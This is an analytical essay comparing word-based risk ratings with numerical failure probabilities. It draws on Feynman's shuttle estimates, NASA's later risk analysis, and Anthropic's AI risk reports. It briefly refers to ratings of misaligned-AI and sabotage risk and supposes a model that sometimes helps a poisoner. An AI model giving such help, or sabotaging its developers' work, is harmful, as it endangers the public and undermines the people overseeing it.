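# Qualitative risk ratings and numerical failure probabilities in spaceflight and AI release documents

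## Two ways to write down the risk of a release

Before an organisation launches people into space or releases a powerful AI model, someone estimates the danger and someone with authority accepts it. The written estimate may be a number, such as a 1 in 100 chance that a flight kills its crew, or a word from a scale, such as "low" or "high".

The best-known numerical example comes from NASA. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that range from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, rates risk in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its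 rating of the risk from misaligned AI (systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Readers can see that the two shuttle figures differ a thousandfold. Two Anthropic employees could sign off on the same "low" rating when their private estimates differed just as much, or matched exactly, and readers couldn't tell which from the word. Numbers can also mislead. A figure of 1 in 100,000 looks like the result of a calculation, but Feynman thought it was a fantasy.

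### The release record and its readers

A release record is the set of documents that state the risk accepted when an organisation approves a launch or an AI release. At NASA, its core is the records of the flight readiness review, the meeting at which NASA decides whether a mission may proceed to launch. Feynman used these records because they set out the arguments for accepting the risks of each flight. NASA's current rule, *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), makes one person, not a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk, and calls for a written account of the decision and the reasons for it.

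AI developers record the risk of a release across several documents. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which rates the catastrophic risk from all its models together, including some that only its own staff use. To find out what risk Anthropic ran by releasing a particular model, a reader may therefore need both the model's system card and a risk report from a different month. The company promises a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

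These documents should state the accepted risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards and that the decision-maker agrees to run. Anthropic asks for the same quantity in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, and calls it "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". An entry is hard to interpret if it omits the baseline. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its own systems add to what other developers already impose and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be small even when the industry-wide risk is large.

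People who read a release record before the decision want something different from those who read it afterwards. Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. All these readers can ask an author what "low" meant. Later the report goes to the board, to a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to at least 200 employees in unredacted form, and to the public with redactions. In some cases outside reviewers receive a nearly complete copy and publish their comments. An investigator or a citizen who reads the public version two years later has only the text. Most late readers are in a similar position, though Feynman was able to interview the engineers.

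### The three parts of a failure probability

A failure probability is the numerical chance that a defined bad event happens in a defined unit of exposure, such as one flight. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes qualitative analysis, which generally yields adjectives, from quantitative analysis, which yields a probability of failure within a given time frame. The analyst computes this probability per unit of time or per operation.

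An engineer might write that there is a 1 in 200 chance that the crew dies on one flight. If the engineer left out the event and wrote only "1 in 200 per flight", the number could refer to crew deaths, the loss of the vehicle or a mission that turns back early. A safe abort would count as a failure if the number covers missions that turn back early, but as a success of the escape system if it covers only crew deaths.

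Leaving out the unit does more damage because it is harder to notice. If *p* is the chance of losing the crew on one flight, and flights are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 in 200 per flight, a programme of 100 flights has about a 39% chance of losing at least one crew. If the engineer had meant 1 in 200 for the whole programme, the risk on each flight would be about 1 in 20,000. Even a careful estimate looks different in different units. Feynman's guess of one new engine fault per 250,000 seconds of operation equals 1 in 500 per engine per mission, because an engine runs for about 500 seconds on a flight.

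Without the number, of course, the sentence reports only that astronauts can die, which everyone knew.

Choosing a unit of risk is awkward for AI because a developer could count risk per conversation, per user, per year or over the whole life of a model. If a model gave serious help to a poisoner in one conversation out of a billion, then at 500 million conversations a month it would do so about six times a year, even though the risk per conversation sounds negligible.

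NASA's rule divides risk into similar parts: a scenario that leads to harm, its likelihood, and its consequences. The scheme goes back to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which defines risk as a "set of triplets" that answer what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. A risk usually includes more than one scenario, and NASA warns that listing separate dangers to a crew may not be enough for some decisions, which need the total probability of losing the crew from all causes. NASA also says that when harm depends on someone choosing to attack, the frequency of attacks may be hard to state with confidence, even in words. It recommends a conditional likelihood instead, which leaves that frequency out of the estimate. Much of the concern about AI misuse also involves harm that depends on someone choosing to attack.

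### Four meanings of one word

A risk rating is a word from an ordered scale that describes how likely or how bad harm is, after accounting for safeguards. A capability rating is a word or level that describes what an AI model can do, but not how likely harm is. Both use the same few words, and a risk rating can refer to likelihood, expected harm (the chance of an event multiplied by its size) or partly the assessor's confidence. The invented entries below all use "low".

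| What "low" describes | Invented entry | What would change the word |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Chemistry: low", because the model handles school questions and fails at harder ones | A more capable model; better safeguards would make no difference |
| Likelihood | "Fraud: low", because few users will try it this year and filters will stop most of them | More attempts or weaker filters |
| Expected harm | "Outage: low", because an outage is quite likely but would cost each user only an hour's work | A change in either the chance or the damage |
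| Confidence | "Sabotage: low", because the evidence points to "very low" but the assessor ran few tests and went up a step | More testing, with the same model and the same safeguards |

Real documents use these meanings side by side. Anthropic announced on its policy page (2026) that its risk reports would "quantify risk", but the first, its *Risk Report* (2026) of February, gives its overall ratings in words. The summary table lists "high levels" of biology and chemistry knowledge for the model Claude Opus 4.6. A few rows down, the risk that individuals or small groups use the company's models to get known kinds of chemical or biological weapons is rated "very low but not negligible". These entries are consistent because the first describes capability and the second describes the risk that remains after filters, vetting of exempted users and controls against theft. The entry for novel weapons,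 "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", separates the rating from the confidence in it. Elsewhere, Anthropic uses expected harm in a footnote. If AI sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, Anthropic would count the sabotage as about half as harmful as the catastrophe.

Expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, can hide differences that people care about. A 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. Paté-Cornell calls this product an insufficient definition of risk because a cautious decision-maker gives extra weight to the extremes. She also objects to adjectives, because they often mix what the experts know with what they or their managers want. "Low" can easily come to mean "low enough", which is a decision that the person who accepts the risk should make separately from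 the estimate. She still accepts qualitative judgement where the right response is obvious or where an emergency allows nothing else.

### Words with numbers attached, and numbers that are not risks

Some intelligence, climate and aviation documents use an intermediate form, a word with a published number range. A hypothetical scale might define "low" as anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per flight. The reader then knows the rough size of the estimate, but not the exact figure. Assessors who estimate 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 1,100 would both write "low", while a third who estimates 1 in 900 would write a different word despite nearly agreeing with the second.

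NASA prefers numbers where possible because they make alternatives easier to compare. For qualities that are hard to measure, it allows scales with "binning" criteria, which are written rules for assigning cases to categories. These rules need not include probabilities, so a scale can define its categories precisely without indicating how often harm will occur.

AI documents contain many numbers, but most are test scores, not probabilities of harm. If a model answers 80% of the questions in a virology exam correctly, we can't infer the probability of an attack from that score. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of eight public release documents, traces the steps from a test score to a release decision, each of which adds uncertainty. A score indicates a capability under test conditions, and that capability may matter for some threat. The threat may justify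 a threshold (a level fixed in advance that triggers a duty), the threshold may call for a safeguard, and the safeguard may support a decision to release.

To turn the exam result into a failure probability, an analyst would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how many of them will get past the safeguards, and how many of those could finish the work that the exam never covered. The score helps estimate only part of that last number, and how much it helps depends on how closely the test matches real conditions. Paté-Cornell writes that in engineering, data are more useful the closer the tested part and its surroundings are to the real ones. Samadi notes that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warned in the system card for its o1 model that its evaluations gave a lower bound on potential risk, because better prompting or longer runs could bring out more ability.

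Some test results are probabilities, but of an event other than the harm itself. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, its failure probability is 1% per request. A user who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and several more steps would have to follow before any harm occurred. A developer can assess these stages separately. According to Samadi, Meta's report on its Muse Spark model put the model's chemistry and biology capability in a probable high-risk category before safeguards, then argued separately that the risk remaining after safeguards was acceptable.

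### Three tests for a release record

Rockets and AI models fail in such different ways that a direct comparison of their risk figures would mean little. A reader can still ask the same three questions about any release record, whether it gives a qualitative rating or a numerical probability.

The disagreement test is whether two reviewers who disagree would leave visibly different entries. If one puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 50 and the other at 1 in 5,000, their numbers will show the disagreement, provided that both are recorded. A single official figure can hide an engineer's dissent as thoroughly as a word can. Disagreement that is missing from a rating may still appear alongside it. The independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's case on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak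 without more analysis and experiments. A reader has to open METR's review to learn this. Under its policy, Anthropic now asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to state where and why they disagree with key claims.

A record passes the audit test if an outsider can later use it to find out what risk the organisation accepted. That person needs the event, the unit, the level of risk and the safeguards the estimate assumed. Samadi applies a similar standard to system cards, rating them higher when an external reader can reconstruct the path from measured capability to release decision. Secrecy complicates the test, because a record that is complete for insiders may be useless to everyone else. Anthropic's policy counts a report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

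The evidence test is whether events can count against the entry. One accident does not refute an estimate of 1 in 100, but the estimate determines how surprising the accident should be. The probability of at least one loss in the first 20 flights is about 18% if the true risk is 1 in 100 per flight, and about 1 in 5,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. The accident is about 900 times more probable on the higher estimate, so anyone who held the lower one has to explain it. A verbal rating gives no such probability unless its author adds one, though events can still change the rating or the confidence placed in it. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion had the model not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic changed one of its past ratings from "very low" to "low" after it discovered a gap in its safeguards, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic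 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. With a verbal rating, it is harder to know in advance which incidents, and how many, should be enough to change it.

Nobody can check a qualitative rating or a numerical probability for the rarest and worst events by waiting for enough failures to count. People then have to rely on near misses, which they can interpret in opposite ways. When the shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, NASA officials took this as a sign that the seals were good enough, while Feynman saw the damage as a warning that the real probability of failure was not so small.

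## The shuttle estimates Feynman collected after Challenger

The commission published Feynman's observations as Appendix F of its report. They include about ten failure probabilities, some for a single solid rocket booster, some for the main engines and some for the loss of the whole shuttle. The two boosters flanked a large fuel tank and burned for the first two minutes of a flight. The three main engines, at the back of the orbiter that carried the crew, burned liquid fuel from the tank. A failure in either system could destroy the shuttle, so the chance of losing it from any cause had to be higher than the chance from the boosters or the engines alone.

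The estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are for the whole shuttle. Feynman attributed the first to working engineers and the second to NASA's management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He reported no calculation behind either estimate. He concluded that the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent" and warned that it was difficult to be more accurate. The figures for the boosters and the engines show more clearly how people arrived at their numbers.

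### Counting failed rockets

To estimate the risk of booster failure, Louis Ullian reviewed earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Ullian was the range safety officer, responsible for protecting people on the ground from stray rockets. Some of the failures came from the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding their mistakes, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. He wrote that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the chance below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time.

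All these figures are for one rocket. The shuttle had two boosters, so Feynman doubled the probabilities, from 1 in 50 per booster to 1 in 25 per flight, and from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. A 1988 National Academies report also started from 1 in 50 for a mature design and gave 1 in 25 for a pair.

The downward steps are judgements, since no launch record can show how much careful inspection lowers the probability of failure. But each step has a stated reason, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and keep the rest. The National Academies report also compared the shuttle's booster with its predecessors. A second rubber seal in the joint suggested a lower probability of failure than the historical record did, while the shape of the insulation suggested a higher one.

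NASA officials objected that Ullian had counted uncrewed rockets. The objection was reasonable, because people take more care with crewed vehicles, but Feynman had already allowed for that care when he lowered the estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. To lower it further to 1 in 100,000, the extra care would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 remaining failures.

Ullian had already had this argument with NASA. In a lecture on the investigation, Feynman (1987) explained that Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges, so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Senior NASA officials told him to leave them off because the shuttle was so safe. Ullian put the danger at about 1 in 100, which he thought was enough to justify the charges, and the officials put it at 1 in 100,000. The gap was hard to miss, and it mattered to the decision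 because a precaution that makes sense against a 1 in 100 danger may not be worth its cost and weight if the danger is a thousand times smaller.

### Five estimates for the engines

Feynman based his estimate for the main engines on running time. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, in flight and on test stands, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of the failures came in the first 125,000 seconds and three in the next 125,000. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the later rate implies roughly a 1 in 83 chance of serious failure per engine per mission.

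Feynman assumed a lower rate than that because engineers had studied each fault and had probably fixed many of them. He allowed for further improvement and guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. This gives his estimate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, about one-sixth of the rate in the engines' recent record.

Feynman then had to judge what the risk for one engine meant for a whole mission. If every unknown engine fault ended the mission, the risk from three engines would be about 1 in 167. But some failures would stay inside one engine, and the shuttle could abort on the other two. He concluded only that, because of unknown engine faults alone, the chance of mission failure could not be put below 1 in 500. Known problems that the engineers had not yet solved would add to it.

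Feynman then listed estimates of the total probability of failure from engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines; engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center; the NASA managers they reported to; and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure due to the engines | Failures to expect in 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 | 10 to 20 |
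| Marshall engineers | 1 in 300 | About 3 |
| Feynman, for unknown faults only | At least 1 in 500 | At least 2 |
| Rocketdyne engineers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

The engine estimates differed among engineers as well as between engineers and managers. The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers differed from that of NASA's managers by a factor of 10, and from that of Marshall's engineers by a factor of about 33. Feynman's opening paragraph, like many retellings, describes only a split between engineers and managers, and he gave no reason for the difference between the two groups of engineers. Rocketdyne sold the engines, which might have made its staff optimistic, but it had also built them, so its staff may have known of fixes that others had not heard about.

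Part of the disagreement between the estimates could come from the wording. Feynman put the four outside estimates in a parenthesis and called each one "the total probability", without repeating the event or the unit. From the surrounding text, he seems to have meant the combined chance of mission failure from the three engines on one flight. If Rocketdyne's engineers had a single engine in mind, or only failures that would destroy the shuttle, they disagreed with Marshall less than it appears. Nobody can settle this from Appendix F, so these numbers only partly pass the audit test.

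### A probability for the plutonium

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had to put a failure probability in writing because it planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a probe to Jupiter. Galileo drew its electricity from a radioisotope thermoelectric generator (RTG), which uses the heat of decaying plutonium, and an explosion during launch could have scattered the plutonium. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) note in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that NASA needed probabilistic studies before it could launch the probe. An analyst of such a launch estimates the chance of an accident, then the chance that the accident breaks open the generator, and then how far the plutonium would spread and whom it would harm. The first estimate is needed to calculate the overall risk because the later ones apply only if an accident happens.

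Until Challenger, NASA relied on design-oriented techniques for crewed flight instead of probabilistic risk assessment, according to Bell and Esch (1989) in *The Space Shuttle*. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the events that lead to it. Design-oriented techniques include lists of hazards, studies of how each part could fail, and registers of the parts whose failure would be most serious. Engineers use them to decide what to fix, without needing to estimate how often anything will fail.

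In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones traces this preference to the moon landings. An early NASA analysis put Apollo's chance of success at less than 5%. The agency's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. NASA then landed crews on the moon in six of seven attempts, which made its distrust of such forecasts understandable. Jones, however, credits Apollo's success to the fear of failure, which made people plan conservatively and take extreme care. On that view, the forecast was wrong partly because people had taken the danger seriously.

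Jones, who relies here on Bell and Esch, counts three probabilistic studies of the shuttle before Challenger, all needed because of the plutonium. The first found that the greatest risk lay in the solid rocket boosters, which had historically failed on about 1 launch in 40. NASA instead made an "engineering judgment" and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000.

Reviewers for the Air Force objected that the first study had gathered failure data and then disregarded them, and that its risk levels had been assigned arbitrarily, "apparently per sponsor direction". They found "no quantitative justification at all" for the assumed figures. Based on the boosters' track record, they estimated the chance of a booster failure at about 1 in 100. NASA did not adopt this estimate. An internal safety analysis by its Johnson Space Center assigned a probability of 1 in 100,000 to the kind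 of booster failure that later destroyed Challenger.

The estimates based on history range from Ullian's 1 in 25 to the Air Force's 1 in 100, a difference of only a factor of four. That is about as much as one would expect from analysts who make different choices about which rockets to count and how much improvement to allow for. The figures NASA assumed range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a factor of 100.

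Feynman quoted from a Johnson document dated 15 February 1985, *Space Shuttle Data for Planetary Mission RTG Safety Analysis*, which is probably the same internal analysis. It states that because the shuttle carries people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The document then contrasts two philosophies, "numerical probability usage" for uncrewed programmes and "engineering judgment" for crewed ones, and cites NASA's historical success in support of the second. Feynman found this inconsistent, because NASA was appealing to history while refusing to count failures as Ullian had done. He also asked why, if engineering judgement was to replace numbers, the judgements of NASA's engineers and management differed so much.

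Other documents about the plutonium raise the same doubt about what a reassuring phrase means. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Cargo Seen Risky for Shuttle Flights*, published nine days after the accident, NASA's safety analysis for Galileo and a second probe, Ulysses, gave ranges for the force of an explosion, including 740 to 7,800 pounds per square inch if the shuttle's destruct charges went off. The newspaper also quoted a draft environmental impact statement, according to which the risk "should be small". That phrase could be a forecast or a requirement, and either way a reader would learn little from it about the chance of an explosion.

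NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 was thus attached to at least three events. The Johnson analysis gave it as the chance of a booster failure. Feynman reported it as management's estimate for the engines in his list, and for the loss of the whole shuttle in his opening paragraph. These can't all be right if an engine failure means losing the shuttle. Two independent dangers of 1 in 100,000 already add up to about 1 in 50,000, without counting the fuel tank, the heat shield or the landing. Someone who had combined estimates for the parts would have noticed this, so 1 in 100,000 looks more like a way of writing "extremely safe" in digits. Jones comes close to this reading when he writes that NASA confused desire with reality and put the risk at a level that people would find acceptable.

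Jones calls the Apollo-era administrator's decision to end risk analysis the fundamental cause of the Challenger disaster. The plutonium studies cast some doubt on this, because before the accident NASA had access to an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 100 for the part that failed, and it flew anyway. Jones could reply that these studies came too late to matter much. He objects to the shuttle's design, which had no escape system and put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them. A good estimate would have been most useful before engineers settled those choices.

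### What the flight readiness records contained

The records of the flight readiness reviews contained certification rules, a history of the exceptions NASA had made to them, and arguments for accepting risks. Many of these arguments used running times and safety margins, but Feynman found no failure probability worth quoting in the records.

Feynman's most detailed example is the engines' turbine blades. NASA at first seems to have followed a Federal Aviation Administration practice. Before an engine could run for a given time, two sample engines had to run for twice that time without failing. NASA later applied the rule to components instead of whole engines, and then cracks turned up in the blades of a fuel pump. The earliest appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, so NASA made that the limit. When someone objected that this gave up the factor of two, officials pointed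 to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks and argued that 1,375 was conservative because it was less than half of that. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them, and about two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond 1,375 seconds had cracks.

Some people at NASA also argued that a crack need not count as a failure, because it grows slowly enough for inspectors to find it before the blade breaks. If only a broken blade counted, no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that this might be true, but doubted that anyone knew cracks would always grow slowly enough. The certification rule gave a time limit that looked exact to the second, but not the chance that a blade would break before then. Officials made a similar argument about the damaged booster seals, which the designers had not meant to burn at all. They claimed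 a "safety factor of three" because hot gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test.

These arguments relied heavily on past success. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate, which gave almost no basis for choosing between two figures that differed by a factor of 1,000. To support 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence from safe flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

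According to Jones, anyone who wanted to cancel a launch had to present quantitative data in the formal review process, and the worries of respected engineers did not count without it. Nobody had to produce a failure probability to fly. Feynman also noticed that people discussed troublesome parts only at the reviews, when they were deciding whether to launch, and not between flights.

An official who doubted the 1 in 100,000 figure would therefore have had trouble finding it in the release record for a particular mission. It appeared in the plutonium analysis, and managers gave it to Ullian and later to Feynman. The New York Times (2005) adds that before the accident NASA officials regularly gave 1 in 100,000 as the odds of a disaster.

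### The written poll at Marshall

In his 1987 lecture, Feynman described how he got some of his engine figures by making people write them down. The managers of the booster programme had seemed to know little about their engineers' worries, and he wanted to find out whether the engine programme had the same problem. He asked Marshall for a meeting with a couple of engineers and no managers. The managers came anyway, with a 123-page presentation they had put together overnight. After two hours, the group had covered 20 pages.

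Feynman asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as much as they had about the boosters. A middle manager named Lovingood said of course not, and added that he had trained as an engineer. Feynman then asked everyone to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of the engines.

Feynman got four answers. The three engineers used different technical expressions, but all meant about 1 in 200. Lovingood had written "Cannot quantify", followed by a list of the studies, checks and experience that determined reliability. Feynman told him that he had explained how he reached his confidence but not what it was. Lovingood said "100 percent" and, when everyone stared at him, added "minus epsilon", a mathematician's term for a tiny amount. Feynman asked how big epsilon was, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

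The tests and inspections that Lovingood listed in his written answer are reasonable grounds for trusting an engine. The 1988 report from the National Academies separates "psychological" confidence, which comes from believing in one's own competence, from "engineering" confidence, which comes from a deep understanding of the system. Lovingood's list could have supported engineering confidence. But the engineers presumably knew about the same tests, and their failure estimate was 500 times higher than his. They could have agreed with everything in his answer until he gave a number.

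The poll is weak evidence in some respects. The only account is Feynman's, and he told it to entertain an audience the year after the investigation. In the lecture the engineers say 1 in 200, while in Appendix F the engineers at Marshall say 1 in 300, with no mention of a poll. He may have averaged in other conversations or misremembered. The three engineers also worked together and may all have been repeating a figure familiar in their group, in which case their three answers are little more informative than one. These problems make little difference to the gap between the engineers' estimate and Lovingood's, which is 500-fold or 300-fold depending on the version.

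### Whether the numbers or the questions exposed the gap

Asking for numbers may have exposed the disagreement. At Marshall, Feynman first asked whether engineers and managers disagreed. Lovingood said no, and Feynman mentions no objection from the engineers. Within minutes, Feynman asked the same people for probabilities, and the disagreement became obvious to everybody, because comparing 1 in 200 with 1 in 100,000 did not require understanding turbopumps.

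But numbers had been available for some time. The Air Force reviewers had estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 100, and Johnson's analysts at 1 in 100,000. Ullian and senior NASA officials had exchanged the same two figures when discussing the destruct charges. In each case the people involved could see the gap, and NASA kept using its own estimate. No procedure required anyone to reconcile the figures before a launch, and the people who read a plutonium safety analysis did not decide whether a shuttle should fly.

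Unlike those earlier critics, Feynman had the standing to ask again when he got a poor answer. He thought his position on the commission was unusual because he belonged to no organisation that could be used to put pressure on him, whereas the astronaut Sally Ride still worked for NASA and General Donald Kutyna was a serving officer. The commission's executive officer promised to show Feynman's report to everybody, but Feynman discovered that other commissioners had not seen it. He later threatened to take his name off the commission's main report unless, among other things, his own report appeared as an appendix without further changes. If he had given in, the engine estimates might never have reached the public.

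On a visit to Feynman's archive with the podcast Freakonomics, his daughter Michelle found a sheet of paper with the sentence "Space shuttle operations entail a significant degree of risk". Someone, apparently Feynman, had circled it, and there was a note asking how large the reader thought the risk was. NASA's managers and engineers could all have agreed with the circled sentence, even though their numerical estimates of the risk differed.

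The evidence best fits an account in which someone first had to insist on a number to reveal the gap between the estimates, and someone then had to keep asking questions. Having everyone write down their estimates at the same time probably also helped, because the engineers committed to theirs before hearing their manager's.

Feynman's findings on the shuttle's flight software complicate the case for numerical failure probabilities. He judged the software checking to be of the highest quality and saw no sign that people were relaxing their standards. A separate group tested each program as a hostile customer would. Yet he reported no failure probability for the software. A team can evidently manage risk well without one, at least where it can test the product thoroughly on the ground and treats every error as serious. However, he did not describe a written poll of the software staff, so we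 don't know whether they would have agreed on a figure.

The least credible estimate in Appendix F was a number, management's 1 in 100,000. On its own, it may well have misled people more than a phrase such as "very safe", because people could compare it with the figure for airliners. The New York Times reported that the Air Transport Association put the chance of an airliner disaster at 1 in 2,000,000 per flight. Feynman thought the worst consequence of management's claim was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as though the shuttle were about as safe as an airliner. One of them was Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, who died on Challenger. Feynman offered two explanations for the figure. NASA may have wanted to reassure the government in order to protect its funding, or its managers may have sincerely believed it. Jones reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan, after a long study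 of the launch decision, came to see the managers as people who made mistakes while following the rules, which fits the second explanation better. But because the managers had given a number, Feynman could calculate that it implied three centuries of daily launches for each shuttle lost, which anyone who read his report could see was absurd.

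## NASA's shuttle probabilities checked against 135 flights

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Few spacecraft have flown often enough to test an estimate of their failure probability. The shuttle's record can test the estimates Feynman collected and, to some extent, the later ones NASA's analysts calculated from the probabilities of individual failures.

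### NASA's return to probabilistic risk assessment

After Challenger, NASA first reviewed its existing studies of how each part could fail, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the register of critical items grew from 2,369 entries to 4,686. A list that long is of little use to a manager with a fixed budget. The label "Criticality 1" meant that a part's failure was enough to destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, but it didn't indicate how often the part would fail. A part with that label might be less dangerous than a set of backups that tend to fail together. NASA also used risk matrices, which rate the likelihood and severity of each problem as high, medium or low. These helped to sort problems, but NASA couldn't add a "low" for the engines to a "medium" for the heat shield to calculate the risk of a flight.

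The presidential commission had asked for an outside audit of NASA's review, which led to the 1988 National Academies report. Its committee found that earlier estimates of shuttle risk rested almost entirely on subjective judgement, although NASA had test data and engineering analyses it could have used. The report defines a safety risk as the probability of suffering a particular consequence. It also proposes expressing confidence by drawing the estimated frequency of losing a shuttle as a curve whose width reflects the committee's "degree of uncertainty". A manager who felt sure the shuttle was safe would have had to draw a narrow curve and defend its position.

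Many people at NASA resisted probabilistic risk assessment. A complete assessment looked expensive, and some argued that the money would be better spent strengthening the shuttle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon answer that someone still has to decide which part to strengthen. Others distrusted Bayesian probability as too subjective. It treats a probability as a degree of belief to revise as evidence arrives, and NASA had no better alternative with so few flights to count.

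Two pilot studies, of the auxiliary power units and of a system that pressurised the main propulsion system, supported the use of numerical failure probabilities. They found that a few items carried most of the risk and that NASA's qualitative reviews had missed several important ways the systems could fail. Items with lower criticality labels could account for as much as 30% of the overall risk. The study of the power units also showed that a backup can add risk, because each extra unit could leak hydrazine, a flammable, explosive fuel.

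Because Galileo carried plutonium, NASA then had to pay for an independent assessment of the shuttle's ascent. Its median estimate for a shuttle failure was 1 in 78, apparently counting aborted flights as well as accidents. A 1995 study of all phases of a mission put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. Within a decade of the accident, the estimates NASA commissioned had moved close to the engineers' 1 in 100.

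When NASA's staff took over the work in the late 1990s, a review panel that included Paté-Cornell found errors in the risk estimate. The analysts had raised it by assuming that the failure of a critical part always destroyed the shuttle, and lowered it by leaving out less critical parts. They had also mostly ignored both astronauts' mistakes and their ability to rescue a bad situation. The panel couldn't tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low.

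NASA's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the shuttle improved and became part of the record for approving flights. Feynman had found no failure probability worth quoting in earlier flight readiness reviews. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation, describes how the assessment developed from a tool for comparing upgrades into one that supported flight readiness reviews and decisions during flights.

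### One accident chain in the heat shield

NASA also asked Paté-Cornell after Challenger to analyse some aspect of the shuttle. *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003) reports that she chose the heat-shield tiles, hoping to catch the next accident before it happened, and passed over the booster seals because she expected NASA to work on those anyway. She and her student Paul Fischbeck delivered their report in December 1990.

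The tiles protected the orbiter's aluminium skin from the heat of re-entry. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck divide the surface into zones and estimate four probabilities for each. The first is the probability that a tile comes off, either because debris hits it or because its bond is weak. Each later probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic for one zone.

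| Event | Chance, given the events above it | Chance of getting this far on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| A tile comes off | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Neighbouring tiles come off too | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
| Heat burns through the skin under the gap | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The heat destroys a system that the shuttle needs | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5,000 |

The analyst then adds other routes to the same accident. Nine times out of ten the neighbouring tiles stay on, which leaves a smaller gap and perhaps a 1 in 100 chance of burn-through. This route adds about 1 in 11,000, bringing the zone's total to about 1 in 3,400. The analyst repeats this for every zone, and then for every other kind of accident, to get the loss-of-crew probability for a flight.

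Multiplying the probabilities of related failures as if they were independent can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose each of two seals in a joint fails once in 100 flights. If the failures were independent, both seals would fail on the same flight once in 10,000 flights. If cold weather stiffens both, so that the second fails half the time when the first does, they fail together once in 200 flights. The early version of NASA's risk software handled such common causes poorly, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon.

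Cautious inputs also distort estimates. If an analyst doubles each of four probabilities to be safe and then multiplies them together, the result is 16 times as high. Paté-Cornell and Dillon blame this habit for the pessimistic Apollo forecast that turned NASA against numerical risk analysis.

The inputs are also uncertain. If each of the first three probabilities in the table could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and all three were wrong in the same direction, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 185 or as low as 1 in 135,000. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would narrow to about 1 in 750 to 1 in 34,000. An analyst who relies on the same optimistic expert for every link should expect a range closer to the wider one.

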